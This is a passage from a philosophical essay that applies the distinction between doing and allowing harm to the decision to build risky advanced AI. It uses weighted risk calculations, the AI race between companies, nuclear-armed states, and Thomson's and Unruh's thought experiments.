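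Holstein's main objection to Morrow is that the government in his example has only two options. If it could send a plane to drop water on the fire, it should do that instead of flooding the town or letting the city burn. Cutting emissions is the equivalent for the climate. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested a reply on Morrow's behalf, that responsible geoengineering is by definition safer than any future without it, including one with lower emissions. Holstein doubts that anyone could make geoengineering that safe in practice. She also warns that the less risky of two plans can still be unacceptable, such as pushing a woman off a 100-storey building instead of a 200-storey one.

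*Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument* (Svoboda 2015) examines how to judge geoengineering if it really were the best option left in an emergency. Some critics think it might still be wrong, because the emergency could be a dilemma with no permissible option. A less severe view is that governments may choose the lesser evil but should regret the failures that left them with such a choice.

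### AI companies and the race they joined

AI companies often say they have to build advanced AI because their rivals will, but some of them helped create that situation. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about Google controlling advanced AI, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Both groups had reasons to distrust the companies already in the field, and each added another competitor.

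Suppose again that your company could build AI with a 5% risk and so stop a rival that would build it with a 7% risk. If you are not responsible for any of the rival's 7%, you may build only if *w* is below 1.4. If your company's earlier actions are responsible for half of it, the extra weight also applies to 3.5 of the seven points. You may then build if 5*w* is less than 3.5*w* + 3.5, which means *w* must be below about 2.3. If you are responsible for all of it, you compare 5*w* with 7*w*, so you may build however much weight you give to causing deaths.

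This has the strange result that the more a company did to start the race, the easier it becomes to justify its part in it. A company that wanted to build a dangerous system could first provoke a rival and then cite the rival as its reason.

A race also differs from the carbon already in the air because a rival still has to decide to build. A company that provoked the rival has encouraged the danger, but the rival would do the harm. The company may also still be able to slow the race, for instance by supporting an agreement that binds everyone, whereas an emitter can't undo its past emissions merely by stopping. If it can, the company isn't yet limited to choosing between its own system and its rival's.

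### Weighting both sides

A state with nuclear weapons could apply the emitters' argument to the whole background risk. Suppose the state gives deaths it causes three times the weight of deaths it allows (*w* = 3), and it causes half of the background risk, both without AI (*b*) and after AI has succeeded (*c*).

Without AI, the state's own five percentage points count three times and the other five count once, giving a weighted total of

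3 × 5% + 5% = 20%.

If the state builds AI, the 5% risk from AI counts three times. The remaining background risk is one point of the state's own doing and one point of other people's, and it matters only if AI hasn't already caused a catastrophe. The total is

3 × 5% + 0.95 × (3 × 1% + 1%) = 18.8%.

These totals are scores, not probabilities. People's actual chance of dying in a catastrophe is still 10% without AI and 6.9% with it. But building AI now has the lower total, so the weighted rule no longer forbids it. When the extra weight applied only to AI, the rule did forbid building, because the totals were 10% without AI and 16.9% with it.

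How much this helps depends on the share of the background risk that the agent has created.

| Share of the background risk that is the agent's own doing | Building is favoured if *w* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 1.62 |
| 10% | 1.7 |
| 25% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 4.3 |
| 62% or more | No limit |

With *w* at 3, the agent must have created about 43% of the background risk for building to be justified. That is a large share for one government, since other states also have nuclear weapons and many people contribute to the danger from pathogens. The result also assumes that AI would reduce the dangers created by the state and by others in the same proportion. If the remaining 2% came entirely from the state's own weapons, the total with AI would be 20.7%, and the state shouldn't build.

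A private laboratory that didn't help create the background dangers would still have to apply the extra weight to AI alone. With *w* at 3, it would be wrong for the laboratory to build a system that the state could permissibly build. The state would have more freedom to endanger people because it had already endangered them, which is a reason to suspect that the calculation leaves something out.

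### The surgeon who poisoned his patients

*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985) describes a surgeon with five patients who will die without organ transplants. A healthy young man comes in for a check-up, and his organs would save all five, but he refuses to give them up. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong for the surgeon to cut him up.

Thomson then adds that the surgeon caused the patients' illness. Last autumn he was overworked and carelessly gave them a chemical that destroyed their organs. If he doesn't operate, he will have killed five people rather than one. In a worse version, he poisoned them on purpose because they had left him money in their wills, and now regrets it. Thomson thinks it would still be wrong for him to kill the young man, even though refusing means he will have murdered five people.

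She accepts that killing five people is worse than killing one. If the surgeon lets his patients die, he will have done something worse than if he had operated. But she thinks this doesn't settle which act he may choose now. The same objection applies to the state's totals. They may show which choice would leave the state with the worse record, but that doesn't permit the state to create a new danger.

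Unlike the state, the surgeon would use the young man's body as a means of saving the others. But the woman with the poisoned teapot may not drive over a stranger to deliver her warning either, even though the stranger is only in her way. Unruh reaches much the same verdict whether she poisoned the tea maliciously, carelessly or by an innocent mistake.

The young man also gains nothing from the operation, whereas everyone might gain from AI. So suppose the surgeon has only a risky antidote, which would probably save the five patients but might kill them sooner. He may offer it to them, but he may not force it on a patient who is awake and refuses, even though he poisoned her.

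The surgeon would also save five of his own victims for each person he killed, whereas the state would prevent only 1.62 expected deaths for each one it caused, even if it had created all the background risk. Someone who agrees with Thomson and wants to defend the state therefore has to rely on some other difference, such as everyone sharing the benefits.

### Harms already started and harms still to come

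Thomson does let some people choose the lesser of two harms that they would cause themselves. The driver of a runaway trolley will kill five workmen if he carries straight on, or one if he steers onto another track. She thinks he may turn because he has not yet done either harm, whereas the surgeon has already poisoned his patients. She admits that this is puzzling, and asks, "Why should the present tense matter so much?"

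A state with nuclear weapons is partly like each of them. It built its weapons long ago, but it also chooses every day to keep them ready, so some of the danger comes from what it will do next. It might therefore claim to be in the driver's position. But the driver is allowed to turn onto the one workman only because his brakes have failed, and if they worked, he would have to stop.

Many states could reduce the danger from their own weapons without building AI. If the state in the calculation removed four of the five percentage points of risk it is responsible for, its weighted total without AI would fall from 20% to 8%, below the 18.8% it would reach by building AI. Giving up weapons would sometimes raise the risk by tempting an enemy to attack, and the state's position would then be closer to the driver's. But it should first try the steps that carry less risk, such as taking missiles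 off high alert or negotiating cuts that its rivals can verify.

Unruh explains why past responsibility matters without permitting new harm. In her view, we have special duties to people we have wronged by putting them in danger, so the woman with the teapot must warn her victims before she rescues others.

Unruh considers a version in which the woman isn't sure whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea. Unruh thinks the woman may go back to save the five who might drink it instead of saving five strangers who have certainly swallowed arsenic, even if she is only 75% sure that the tea is poisoned. If her choice is justified only because the lives she has endangered count for more, each must count for at least a third more than a stranger's.

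Even a much larger bonus for past victims might not change the verdict on AI. Suppose deaths from dangers the state has already created count twice as much as deaths it merely allows, and deaths from a new danger count three times as much. If the state created half the background risk, its weighted total would be 15% without AI and about 17.9% with it, so it still shouldn't build AI. The verdict would change only if deaths from its old dangers counted about 2.7 times as much as deaths it merely allows, almost as much as deaths from a new danger. Thomson would object even then, because she doesn't think past guilt can be traded against a new killing.

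Unruh extends these duties to people we can foresee endangering in the future. Someone who tends to drive home drunk should order a taxi before going out, even if donating the fare to charity could have saved a life. Similarly, an AI company that expects its next system to be dangerous should spend more on preventing that danger than it would have to spend on an equal danger that someone else created.

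If past responsibility works in this way, nuclear-armed states and AI companies that helped to start the race should sacrifice more than other agents to reduce the dangers they created, and should deal with those dangers before equally serious ones created by others. But the highest risk they may impose by building AI doesn't change. In the running example, they may build only if *w* is below 1.62, just like a laboratory that had no part in creating the background risk.

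The problem is harder if a state wrongly builds AI and the system works. Unruh discusses a similar case from Jason Hanna. You have endangered five people, and you wrongly save them by pressing a button that will kill someone else. A second button would stop that killing but put the five back in danger. Hanna thinks defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing would have to tell you to press the second button, since it would be odd if you were permitted to let a wrongful act continue when you could easily stop it. Unruh replies that the five are now safe, and that you may have no right to endanger them again. She doesn't think the distinction settles the matter. A state that had come to rely on AI to prevent wars would face the same choice, because switching the system off and leaving it on would both endanger people.
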